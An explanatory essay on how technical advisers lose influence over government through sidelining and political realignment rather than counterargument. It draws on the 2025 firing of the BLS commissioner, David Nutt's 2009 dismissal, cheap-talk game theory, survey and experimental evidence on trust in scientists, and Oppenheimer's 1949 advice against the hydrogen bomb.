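# How technical experts lose policy influence through political realignment rather than counterargument

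## What expert influence is and how it can be lost

Governments take technical advice on subjects that few ministers or legislators can judge for themselves, such as weapons, medicines, the climate and artificial intelligence. This advice comes from individual scientists, civil servants and advisory bodies, which are committees or offices that inform decisions without making them. Expert influence is the difference this advice makes to what a government does. An expert can lose influence to a counterargument, which gives evidence or reasoning against the advice. An expert can also lose it through sidelining, which is the loss of access, a post, an audience or resources, regardless of the merits of the advice.

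The US Bureau of Labor Statistics provides an example of each. The bureau estimates how many people American employers have on their payrolls by surveying a sample of employers every month. Once a year, it checks the total against tax records that cover nearly all employers. In August 2024, a preliminary check indicated that the bureau had counted about 818,000 jobs too many. The bureau corrected its estimate using the better data, and the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, kept her job.

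A year later, on August 1, 2025, the bureau reported weak hiring and cut its figures for earlier months. President Trump fired McEntarfer the same day and called the numbers "rigged", as Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*. This time the bureau's finding held up, and hiring turned out to be even weaker than it had reported. The annual check of February 2026 lowered average job growth for 2025 from roughly 50,000 a month to 15,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*.

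Trump did offer an apparent counterargument, the 818,000 error, but American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* points out that he gave no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data. A revision shows that an estimate was wrong, not that someone manipulated it, and publishing this one in the middle of the 2024 campaign was unlikely to help the Democrats. Firing the commissioner could not have fixed a bad estimate either. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the commissioner plays no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release.

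### The channels

To influence policy, good advice has to reach a decision-maker early enough to affect the decision. It does so through a few channels, which a government can close one at a time.

Access to information is the most basic part of expert influence. An adviser who cannot see the classified data or the draft policy cannot say what is wrong with it. Access also means attending the meetings where decisions are made. The Government Office for Science's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials* tells UK departments to seat their chief scientific adviser on the executive board, where appropriate.

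An official post entitles an expert to be consulted and gives their advice more weight. Control of a report is separate from the post, as McEntarfer's case shows. Trump removed her from her post, but career staff kept compiling the monthly report, so the bureau could publish an even worse figure six months later. Officials who can edit, delay or withhold a report can silence its writers without dismissing anyone. *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists accusations of this kind against the George W. Bush administration, including suppressed findings, political screening of committee members and scientific material deleted from government websites. The White House science office disputed some of the details.

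Expert advice depends on funding for staff and data. Under the UK government's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021), government departments provide the funds, and they are often the ones receiving the advice. Cutting a budget attracts less notice than firing a commissioner and may do more lasting damage. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reported heavy staff losses at the labor bureau and the Census Bureau, and experts there expected the lost skills to take a long time to replace.

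The remaining channel is the public. An expert whom officials ignore can still make their position uncomfortable by giving lectures and writing for newspapers, but only as long as the public believes the expert. Bloom and colleagues found that measures of economic policy uncertainty rose sharply after McEntarfer's firing. They also estimated, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that preserving trust in the bureau brings about $25 in benefits for every $1 of its budget. One of them, Erica Groshen, used to run the bureau.

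The channels of influence also reinforce one another. *Strange Stability*, the historian Benjamin Wilson's book on Cold War arms experts, reviewed by Matias (2026), describes scientists who simultaneously advised the government, campaigned in public for arms control and took contracts from weapons makers. An expert in that position has much to lose besides an argument, and listeners may reasonably want to know about those interests.

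### Political realignment

Political realignment affects advisers in two ways. After a change of government, the new ministers or president inherit advisers whom their opponents chose, and may discount their advice. Even without an election, people can come to associate a subject or a group of experts with a particular party. They then associate anyone who speaks about that subject with the party too.

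The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in January 2024 with support from both parties, and JD Vance and Marco Rubio were among the Republicans who voted in favor, according to Hussein and Olson (2025) in *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support*. By August 2025, when Trump fired McEntarfer and called the commissioner "a Biden Appointee", Vance was vice president and Rubio was secretary of state. The bureau had not changed how it counted jobs in any way that would explain the difference. The partisan label may have attached to McEntarfer more than to the profession, since Trump eventually chose Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, as the replacement. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, gives the vote as 51 to 47, but the Senate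 was voting on dozens of nominees at once, so the count is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

### Claims and recommendations

A government can reject expert advice without sidelining the experts. Suppose a climate scientist says that carbon emissions will warm the climate and recommends a carbon tax. The first statement is factual, but the recommendation also assumes that the avoided warming is worth the cost, that a tax works better than the alternatives, and that the people who would pay it should. A legislator who rejects any of these assumptions can vote against the tax and still accept all of the physics.

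Gossop and Hall (2009), in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers*, note that British ministers have no obligation to accept their experts' recommendations and have often rejected expert advice to raise alcohol taxes. Ministers could do that without denying that heavy drinking is harmful, and this is how advice normally works. The trouble starts when an official who dislikes a recommendation attacks the factual claim behind it, or the person making it, instead of defending the value judgment behind the decision to reject it.

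Experts blur the line too. The political scientist Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* opens with a visitor who wants to know where to eat dinner. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2012) describes how different experts would respond. The Pure Scientist hands the visitor the government's dietary guidelines and leaves it there. The Science Arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, the Issue Advocate pushes one restaurant, and the Honest Broker lays out the options. Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate but warns against a fifth, the Stealth Issue Advocate, who pushes one restaurant while claiming only to report the science. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he calls this "the fastest route to pathologically politicizing science". If a scientist presents a carbon tax as something the science requires, anyone who opposes the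 tax has a reason to attack the science.

The distinction matters more for some decisions than for others. People in the path of a tornado all want to live, so a good forecast nearly settles what they should do. Pielke contrasts this with abortion policy, where people disagree about the ends and no forecast will reconcile them. He also concedes that a single person can rarely act as an honest broker in a heated dispute, and thinks committees do it better. Some scholars of science and technology doubt the ideal itself. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency, so analysts should admit their partisanship and use it to help solve shared problems.

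Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, raises a harder problem in *The Fifth Branch*, a book about scientists who advise regulators. Its main finding, as Jasanoff summarizes it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that advisers and officials draw the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than in advance. In a paper on the same theme, Jasanoff describes this happening when an agency writes a rule. Opponents pick the evidence apart and expose its uncertainties, the agency has to rebuild a plausible scientific case, and everyone uses words like "science" and "policy" to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

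When the only data on a chemical come from rats, someone must choose a safety margin for humans. Whether the expert panel or the minister makes that choice depends on whether it counts as science or policy. Drawing the line between the two can therefore be a way to sideline experts. In 1954, for example, a government lawyer asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer whether advising on military strategy went beyond a scientist's "proper function", as Crease recounts in *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice*. Jasanoff's point does not abolish the distinction, since "this will warm the climate" is a factual claim on anybody's account, but it is a reason to check who drew the line in a given dispute, and when.

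### Three questions

Three questions help to tell an expert who lost an argument from one whom a government sidelined.

*Was the advice answered on its merits before the adviser lost standing?* The evidence is dated documents, such as minutes, a minister's reasons for rejecting a report, a review by a rival panel, or a critical paper. The reply has to address what the adviser claimed, so "I have lost confidence in you" doesn't count. A rebuttal that appears only after the removal may be correct, but it cannot have been the reason for the removal.

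*Did new evidence arrive?* The relevant evidence is data or experiments that appeared after the expert gave the advice but before the expert was removed, and that would have changed the mind of a specialist with no political stake. If such evidence exists, the expert may have deserved to lose influence even though nobody wrote a formal reply.

Later measurements can show whether a claim survived the adviser's removal, as can the conclusions of successors or of equivalent bodies abroad. A claim survives if people who examine the evidence still accept it, even if the government ignores it for decades. A claim that turned out true may still have been poorly supported when the adviser made it, so officials who doubted it then were not necessarily unreasonable.

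For McEntarfer and the weak hiring figures the answers are no, no and yes. The next case is messier.

### David Nutt, 2009

British law sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, which set the maximum penalties. In 2004 the government moved cannabis down from B to C. Three years later the Home Secretary (the interior minister), worried about stronger strains, asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs to review that decision. The council reported in 2008 that cannabis probably had a weak causal link to psychotic illness, and recommended leaving it in class C. David Nutt, a psychiatrist who became the council's chairman that year, explained in a lecture that, on the council's analysis, cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers were about 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. According to *Estimating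 drug harms* (Nutt, 2009), preventing one episode of schizophrenia would mean stopping some 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis.

The Home Secretary at the time, Jacqui Smith, told Parliament that she accepted all of the council's 21 recommendations except those on classification. She cited public perception, policing priorities and the need for caution where the harm was in doubt. She rejected the classification advice openly, and her decision did not depend on the council being wrong about the size of the risk. Nutt answered the appeal to caution by pointing out that parents who avoided the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a precaution, because of what he called "false science", had left children exposed to measles.

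In the lecture, published in October 2009, Nutt also said that scientists had "won the intellectual argument" over ecstasy, which the government had kept in class A against the council's advice. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt the day after publication. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," Johnson wrote in a letter quoted in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009). Nutt replied that the two overlap. In *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009), Johnson adds that he dismissed Nutt because nobody can be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy, not because of Nutt's views.

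Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) defends Johnson's dismissal of Nutt on the ground that Nutt had accepted the terms of the job. Ministers may well share less with an adviser who contradicts them in public. But Richard Garside, whose organization hosted the lecture, insisted in an *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that Nutt had spoken as an academic and not as the council's chairman. The dispute was over where to draw the line between science and policy, much as Jasanoff would predict.

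Nutt was partly answered on the merits. The psychiatrist Robin Murray had publicly disputed his account of cannabis and psychosis that same month, but Johnson did not base the dismissal on Murray's argument or any other scientific one. New evidence did not support the government's case either. In Parliament, Johnson agreed with a colleague that lowering cannabis's class would have been irresponsible if it had led more young people to use the drug. Jones (2009), in *Scientific Advice and Government*, pointed Johnson to the Home Office's own survey, in which use among 16-to-24-year-olds fell from 25.3% in 2003/04 to 18% in 2007/08, while cannabis was in class C. That does not show that the lower class caused the fall, a point Nutt had made in the lecture.

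John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed with Nutt that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol or cigarettes. Nutt's broader ranking of drugs by harm had less support. A critic objected that its weights were arbitrary, Nutt conceded its limits, and a new version in 2010 used explicit weights. Cannabis went back to class B in 2009 and remains there.

The case is a useful contrast because neither form of realignment occurred. Labour governed throughout, and its main rival, the Conservative Party, sided with the government over Nutt. The Conservatives' home affairs spokesman, Chris Grayling, called the dismissal "the right one", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. The critics came from more than one party. The Liberal Democrats' science spokesman, Evan Harris, attacked Johnson over the dismissal, and Jones, a Labour MP,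 wrote to Johnson in protest. Even without a realignment, a government can sideline an expert for contradicting it in public, so when a removal follows an election, the timing alone does not prove that the election caused it.

Five council members resigned in protest, and Johnson promised written reasons for any future rejection of the council's advice. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), written in the aftermath, advisers may speak publicly against policy and ministers should explain why they depart from advice. Advisers must also accept that science is "only part of the evidence" and must not undermine "mutual trust". *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) reports that the government kept the "mutual trust" phrase, which scientists had opposed, but dropped another that would have had the two sides work toward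 "a shared position". Nutt still had an audience after losing his post, and in January 2010 he launched an independent drugs committee with private money.

### The selection problem

The sidelined experts people remember are not a fair sample. Suppose governments sideline 100 experts, half of them right, and writers later cover 30 of those who were right and 3 of those who were wrong. Anyone who reads all 33 stories will conclude that about nine in ten sidelined experts are right, when only half were. These numbers are invented, but the bias is plausible because later events remind people of experts who were right, while the removal of someone who was wrong looks like ordinary administration. Gossop and Hall recall that British ministers discounted advice that mad cow disease might spread to humans. People remember that warning because the disease did spread, but it is much harder to name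 the advisers who warned of food scares that never happened.

News coverage also distorts public memory. Nutt's lecture cites a study of Scottish newspapers in the 1990s, which found that they reported 26 of 28 deaths linked to ecstasy but only one of 265 linked to paracetamol. The lecture also mentions a paper on the dangers of ecstasy that a journal retracted because the researchers had given methamphetamine by mistake. The original finding made front pages and the retraction went largely unnoticed, so the wrong claim lasted.

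Famous cases can therefore show how experts are sidelined, but not how often sidelined experts are right, and losing a post is not evidence that an expert's claims are true. If the February 2026 revision had raised the job figures, many people would now remember McEntarfer's firing as justified, even though Trump would have had no better argument for it when he fired her.

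## Why a new government discounts inherited experts

A politician can rationally stop listening to an expert without hearing any argument against the expert's advice. Ministers who cannot check a technical claim have to judge how closely the expert's goals match their own. After an election, new ministers may judge the same expert differently, even though the evidence has not changed.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

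*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome. The adviser can send any message without direct penalty and the listener cannot verify it, so economists call this "cheap talk".

Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defenses, between £0 and £100 million, and thinks every amount in that range is equally likely to be right. An engineer who has studied the river knows the right amount, but worries more about floods than the minister does and always wants to spend £20 million more than that. If the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap between their goals, b, is 0.2. For both, the harm from missing their preferred amount grows with the square of the miss, so missing by £20 million is four times as bad as missing by £10 million.

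If the minister believed every figure, an engineer who knew that £30 million was right would ask for £50 million. The minister would expect this and subtract £20 million. The engineer would then ask for £70 million, the minister would subtract more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

The engineer can still give honest advice in rough categories. Suppose the engineer says only "under £10 million" or "over £10 million", and the minister responds by spending the middle of that range, £5 million or £55 million. An engineer who knows that the right amount is £8 million would like the minister to spend £28 million. That is closer to £5 million than to £55 million, so the engineer truthfully says "under £10 million". If the right amount is £10 million, the engineer would like £30 million, which is equally far from both responses, so the dividing line falls there.

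In general, each category is wider than the one below it by 4b. The number of categories, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, because with any more the lowest category would have no width left. For b = 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the engineer can convey three different messages. For b = 0.2, two categories give 0.8 and three give 2.4, so only two messages work. At b = 0.25 even two categories give exactly 1, and the engineer can convey nothing. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive these cutoffs along with the listener's remaining error, which is the average squared distance between the chosen amount and the right one:

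1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is the error from having only N categories, and the rest is the extra error from their unequal widths. In the table, the typical miss is the square root of the total error, converted back into pounds.

| Gap between goals (b) | Messages (N) | What the engineer can convey | Remaining error | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (£5 million) | 3 | under £13 million, £13–47 million, or over £47 million | 0.0159 | £12.6 million |
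| 0.2 (£20 million) | 2 | under or over £10 million | 0.0608 | £24.7 million |
| 0.25 (£25 million) or more | 1 | nothing | 0.0833 | £28.9 million |

Suppose an election replaces the minister. The old minister's preferred spending differed from the engineer's by £5 million, but the new minister cares more about low taxes, so the gap is now £25 million. The engineer knows as much about the river as before, but the new minister can learn nothing from the engineer's advice and, even without a counterargument, does best to spend £50 million whatever the engineer says.

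This discounting hurts both the government and the engineer. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, his MIT lecture notes, that when preferences take this form, adviser and listener both prefer the more informative exchange. The engineer would gladly promise to be honest, but cannot make the promise binding.

Communication can also fail when the minister and the engineer have the same goals. If the minister expects the engineer's messages to be uninformative and ignores them, the engineer has no reason to choose words carefully, and the messages become uninformative. Economists call this outcome "babbling". Jain and Roy assume that people will settle on the most informative outcome, since both sides prefer it, but they concede that the theory does not rule out babbling. A government that takes office convinced that its predecessor's experts have nothing to tell it could get stuck in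 this outcome.

The model probably overstates how much information people lose. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Truthful AI Advisors* that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the theory predicts. They also gave the adviser's role to eight AI language models, which mostly reported the true value plus their own bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it. Real advisers also have professional norms against lying, which the basic model leaves out.

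### When the bias is only suspected

The model assumes that both sides know b, the gap between their goals. In politics the listener usually has to guess, and a wrong guess can do as much damage as a real conflict of goals. Suppose the gap is £5 million but the new minister is sure it is £25 million. The minister will ignore the engineer and typically miss by £28.9 million. Listening would have cut that to £12.6 million.

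Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an adviser who has exactly the same goals as the decision-maker but cannot prove it. The decision-maker faces a yes-or-no question and thinks the adviser might be the kind of person who says "yes" whatever the evidence. Say that both answers are equally likely at the start, that the adviser reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time, and that the decision-maker sees an even chance that the adviser is biased. When the adviser has no reputation left to protect, Morris's formulas give these results:

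- If the adviser says "no", the decision-maker believes it completely, because a biased adviser would never say so. The probability of "yes" falls from 50% to 10%.
- If the adviser says "yes", the probability rises only to 63%. It would have risen to 83% if the decision-maker had been 90% sure that the adviser was unbiased.

So suspicion weakens an inherited expert's advice only when that advice sounds like the old government's program. The expert should still find it easy to persuade the new government to do what it already wanted to do.

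Advisers who expect to be consulted again also have to protect their reputations. In Morris's model, biased advisers say "yes" more often, so saying "yes" always lowers an adviser's reputation, even if events later prove the adviser right. An honest adviser who wants to influence future decisions therefore has a reason to say "no" even when the evidence supports "yes". If the adviser cares enough about those decisions, the advice conveys no information. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. Concern for reputation also has benefits, because it restrains biased advisers and helps the decision-maker identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the model's parameters.

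The case of the Bureau of Labor Statistics fits this theory poorly, because politicians do not always discount experts as a rational listener would. During the 2024 campaign, the bureau announced that it had overcounted jobs. By Morris's reasoning, this should have made its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, more credible to Republicans, because a commissioner working for the Democrats would have avoided the announcement. Trump instead treated it as a reason to distrust her.

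### The ally principle

A minister who doubts an adviser can look for another. Under the ally principle, a rule of thumb in political science, someone delegating the power to decide or act should choose the person whose views are closest to their own. Dewan and Squintani (2018) find a similar pattern for advice in *Leadership with Trustworthy Associates*. In their model, each group member knows a little about the right decision, and a leader can rely on truthful advice only from members with similar views. A leader with many like-minded colleagues is therefore better informed than one with few, so a group may choose a fairly extreme leader with many allies over an isolated moderate.

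A minister can do better with an adviser who shares the minister's goals than with one who knows more. Suppose a friend shares the minister's goals but can tell only whether the right amount is above or below £50 million. Following the friend's advice leaves a typical miss of £14.4 million. An engineer knows the exact figure, but if the engineer's goals differ from the minister's by £20 million, listening to the engineer leaves a typical miss of £24.7 million. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) similarly proves that, under certain conditions, a listener does better with an adviser who has seen a few pieces of evidence and shares the listener's preferences than with an expert who has seen a vast number and does not.

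The principle also gives a new government a reason to distrust inherited advisers in particular. If the previous government followed it, it chose people whose views were close to its own, so its opponents can take an appointment as a sign that the adviser's views are far from theirs. The inference is much weaker for career staff, or for anyone confirmed with votes from both parties, as McEntarfer was.

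The ally principle has limits. If the engineer's goals differ from the minister's by only £5 million, the typical miss is £12.6 million and the engineer is a better adviser than the friend. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, show that many standard results about delegation depend on assuming that uncertainty about outcomes is fixed. Dewan and Squintani describe this work as showing that a politician may sensibly pick a better-informed official over a like-minded one. If the minister's and engineer's goals differ by £20 million, the minister does better by letting the engineer decide. The engineer will overspend by exactly £20 million, but the typical miss is £24.7 million when the minister listens to the engineer and then decides. This is one argument for giving some decisions to independent bodies, although a minister who has to defend the budget may object.

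### Evidence from experiments and surveys

In the flood example, the minister dislikes the engineer's advice because of what it would cost. Psychologists have tested whether disliking a remedy affects belief in the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In one experiment, all participants read the same forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a policy to deal with it. According to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, and 55% accepted it when the policy relied on the free market. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats, but in the crime study, people who supported gun control were more likely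 to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay's finding goes further than the cheap-talk model, in which a rational listener might suspect that someone who wants a carbon tax is exaggerating the warming. They changed the proposed remedy but kept the same forecaster, and they argue that people resist acknowledging a problem when they dislike the solution that comes with it. An adviser who presents a forecast and a recommendation together therefore risks having both rejected.

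Experts reveal their preferences more directly when they take sides in an election. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and offered them articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants.

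Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, which are large effects for one short message. Trump supporters already trusted *Nature*'s knowledge less than Biden supporters did, and the message made that gap about three and a half times as wide. Among Trump supporters who read about the new design instead, 37% asked for the *Nature* article on vaccines, and the share was 14 points lower among those who read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement had no clear effect on anyone's opinion of the candidates.

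The endorsement had no bearing on whether the vaccine article was accurate. Still, Trump supporters may have been responding to new information about the journal, not just expressing irritation. The effect was two to three times as large among those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. One would expect this difference if people were revising their estimate of the journal's bias, because those who were already sure learned nothing new.

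Trust in scientists in general fell less, by 0.13 standard deviations for their knowledge and 0.16 for their impartiality. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalyzed Zhang's data and confirmed the fall in trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of one for scientists as a whole. Zhang also cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. Endorsing a candidate seems to reduce credibility more than advocating a policy.

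Many American scientists favor one party, and the public can see it. Less than 10% of their federal campaign donations have gone to Republicans in recent years, according to *How Science Got Lost*, an essay from CSPO, a science policy center at Arizona State University. In 2012, 68 Nobel laureates signed a letter supporting Barack Obama's re-election. Science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz reports in The New Atlantis' *The Party of Science Is Over* that only five of the 43 signatories who had donated to politicians had ever given to a Republican. Donors may be more partisan than other scientists, so these figures probably exaggerate how one-sided the profession is.

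Trust in scientists is less lopsided by party than donations are. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey quoted by CSPO, 76% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest, including 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Most Republicans therefore answered favorably on a question about scientists' motives, which comes close to measuring perceived bias. The American pattern is not universal. In an international survey, Cologna (2025) found that the link between political orientation and trust in scientists varied by country and by whether the survey measured orientation as left versus right or as liberal versus conservative.

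Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of a party label from the effect of everything else people know about scientists. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came closer in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* by keeping the adviser the same and changing only the label. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works. Each participant discussed that view with ChatGPT, which they had instructed to persuade participants truthfully. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

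Without any warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% abandoned the view altogether. With the strongest warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points and 22% abandoned the view. That warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). A vaguer warning, about biases that AI companies try to correct, reduced it significantly less than the partisan warnings did.

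ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the label must have caused the difference. But the label reduced the chatbot's effect by only about a quarter, and people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. That looks more like people defending their side than like the minister who calmly ignores the engineer.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and a minister with a staff and a briefing may react differently. But ministers need the public's votes, and an expert whom half the voters distrust is easier to dismiss.

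### When discounting is right

Discounting experts isn't always prejudice, because their values can affect which questions they study, which assumptions they choose and how quickly they correct an error that helps their side. The CSPO essay's example is RCP8.5, a scenario of very high carbon emissions that researchers built as a stress test but many people came to treat as the likely future without new climate policy. Critics showed in 2017 that its assumptions were no longer plausible, and a 2020 commentary in *Nature* argued against using it as a baseline. The essay suggests that the correction came late because it might have looked like a concession to people who deny climate change. It infers this from incentives, without direct evidence that anyone held back, and scientists did make the correction themselves. But a politician who knew nothing about emissions scenarios and assumed some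 exaggeration would have been right in this case.

Sarewitz argues that when science is tied to one party's program, skepticism of it "may not be irrational". He prefers the way two scientists argued about nuclear testing on American television in 1958. Linus Pauling, a chemist and pacifist, said that the fallout from a single hydrogen bomb test would cause birth defects in 15,000 children worldwide. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the bomb, replied that no decent statistics had proved the danger. Neither pretended to be neutral, and the moderator let the viewers decide.

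The theory partly supports Sarewitz. Wolitzky shows that a listener with two advisers can sometimes get the whole truth even when both are biased, because each can expose the other, provided they do not coordinate. This gives a suspicious government a reason to keep the adviser it inherited and add one with the opposite leaning.

A government can also ask a biased adviser to compare options. An engineer who always wants more money for flood defenses may still be honest about which of two towns needs them more, since the ranking does not affect the total. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two products only wants to make a sale. Truthfully saying which one the buyer will like better raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, so the seller has no reason to lie.

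Better still, the adviser can offer evidence that others can check. The cheap-talk model applies only to claims the listener cannot verify, and other specialists can examine the data and calculations behind much scientific advice. A minister cannot do this personally but can ask a specialist with the same goals to do it. Discounting is most reasonable for judgments that nobody else can reproduce, such as a panel's sense of how cautious to be, and least reasonable for measurements.

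Party donations are also a poor guide to bias on any particular question. A virologist who gives money to Democrats probably disagrees with a Republican official about taxes, and perhaps about when to close schools, but that is no reason to think the virologist would misreport how fast a virus spreads.

A government with good reason to distrust an expert's warning can go back to being as uncertain as it was before the warning, but it needs evidence of its own to claim that the danger is small. The minister who learns nothing from the engineer, for example, returns to the starting estimate of £50 million and does not conclude that the river is safe.

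## Removing access: Oppenheimer's security clearance

An adviser whom a minister ignores can still read the papers and attend meetings. On military subjects, a government can end that access by withdrawing the adviser's security clearance, the official permission to see secret information. The best-known person to lose a clearance is Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the nine-member General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear weapons program.

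The loss of Oppenheimer's clearance was the last of three separate losses over more than four years, although people often describe it simply as punishment for opposing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman rejected the committee's advice in January 1950. In 1951 a new design for the bomb undermined much of the technical case for that advice, and Oppenheimer changed his mind. The commission took away his clearance in 1954, under President Eisenhower.

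### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years, but most officials were still shocked, as the physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Another physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

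Atomic bombs release energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and hydrogen bombs release most of theirs by fusing light ones. In the design under discussion, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Igniting the deuterium would almost certainly take some tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen that has to be made in nuclear reactors.

The commission asked its advisers whether to start the crash program. In the General Advisory Committee's report of October 30 (1949), the eight members present agreed unanimously that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort "at the present moment". The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report it asked for studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium, called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and strongly favored the "booster", an atomic bomb strengthened by a small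 amount of fusion.

The members gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing a weapon within five years. They warned that only exploding a weapon could show whether a design worked, and that this might take many tests.

The committee's military argument depended on how blast damage grows with a bomb's energy. They estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A thousand ordinary bombs, spread out, would therefore flatten about ten times as much ground as one Super with the same total energy. The committee could not say which would cost less per square mile destroyed.

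The moral argument was that the Super, unlike a smaller weapon, was useful only against whole cities. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard president James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and said that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviets used one.

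The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used even stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their recommendation was more conditional. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

### The replies and Truman's decision

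The commissioners voted three to two against developing the Super at that time, as Lilienthal (1949) reported in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. The two dissenters, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean thought that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a potential monopoly.

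The most thorough reply came from Brien McMahon, the Democratic senator who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he answered the advisers' arguments almost one by one. He asked why they objected to the Super in particular if ordinary bombs could do the same job, and argued that if it was vastly more destructive, its military value was surely decisive. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

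The objection that a huge bomb adds little when there are few huge targets was weaker than it looked. McMahon accepted that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough to warrant a Super, since Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110. But he answered that a Super could also destroy fleets, oil fields and scattered airfields, and would still work if it missed by ten miles.

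McMahon was more convincing about the Soviets. Some of the advisers had correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have an atomic bomb, but now they thought it might need a decade to build a Super. He also pointed out that the United States had insisted on inspections in every arms control proposal since 1946, whereas Fermi and Rabi would rely on "a mere paper pledge". He saw no moral difference between one explosion that burned 1,000 square miles and 143 that together burned the same area.

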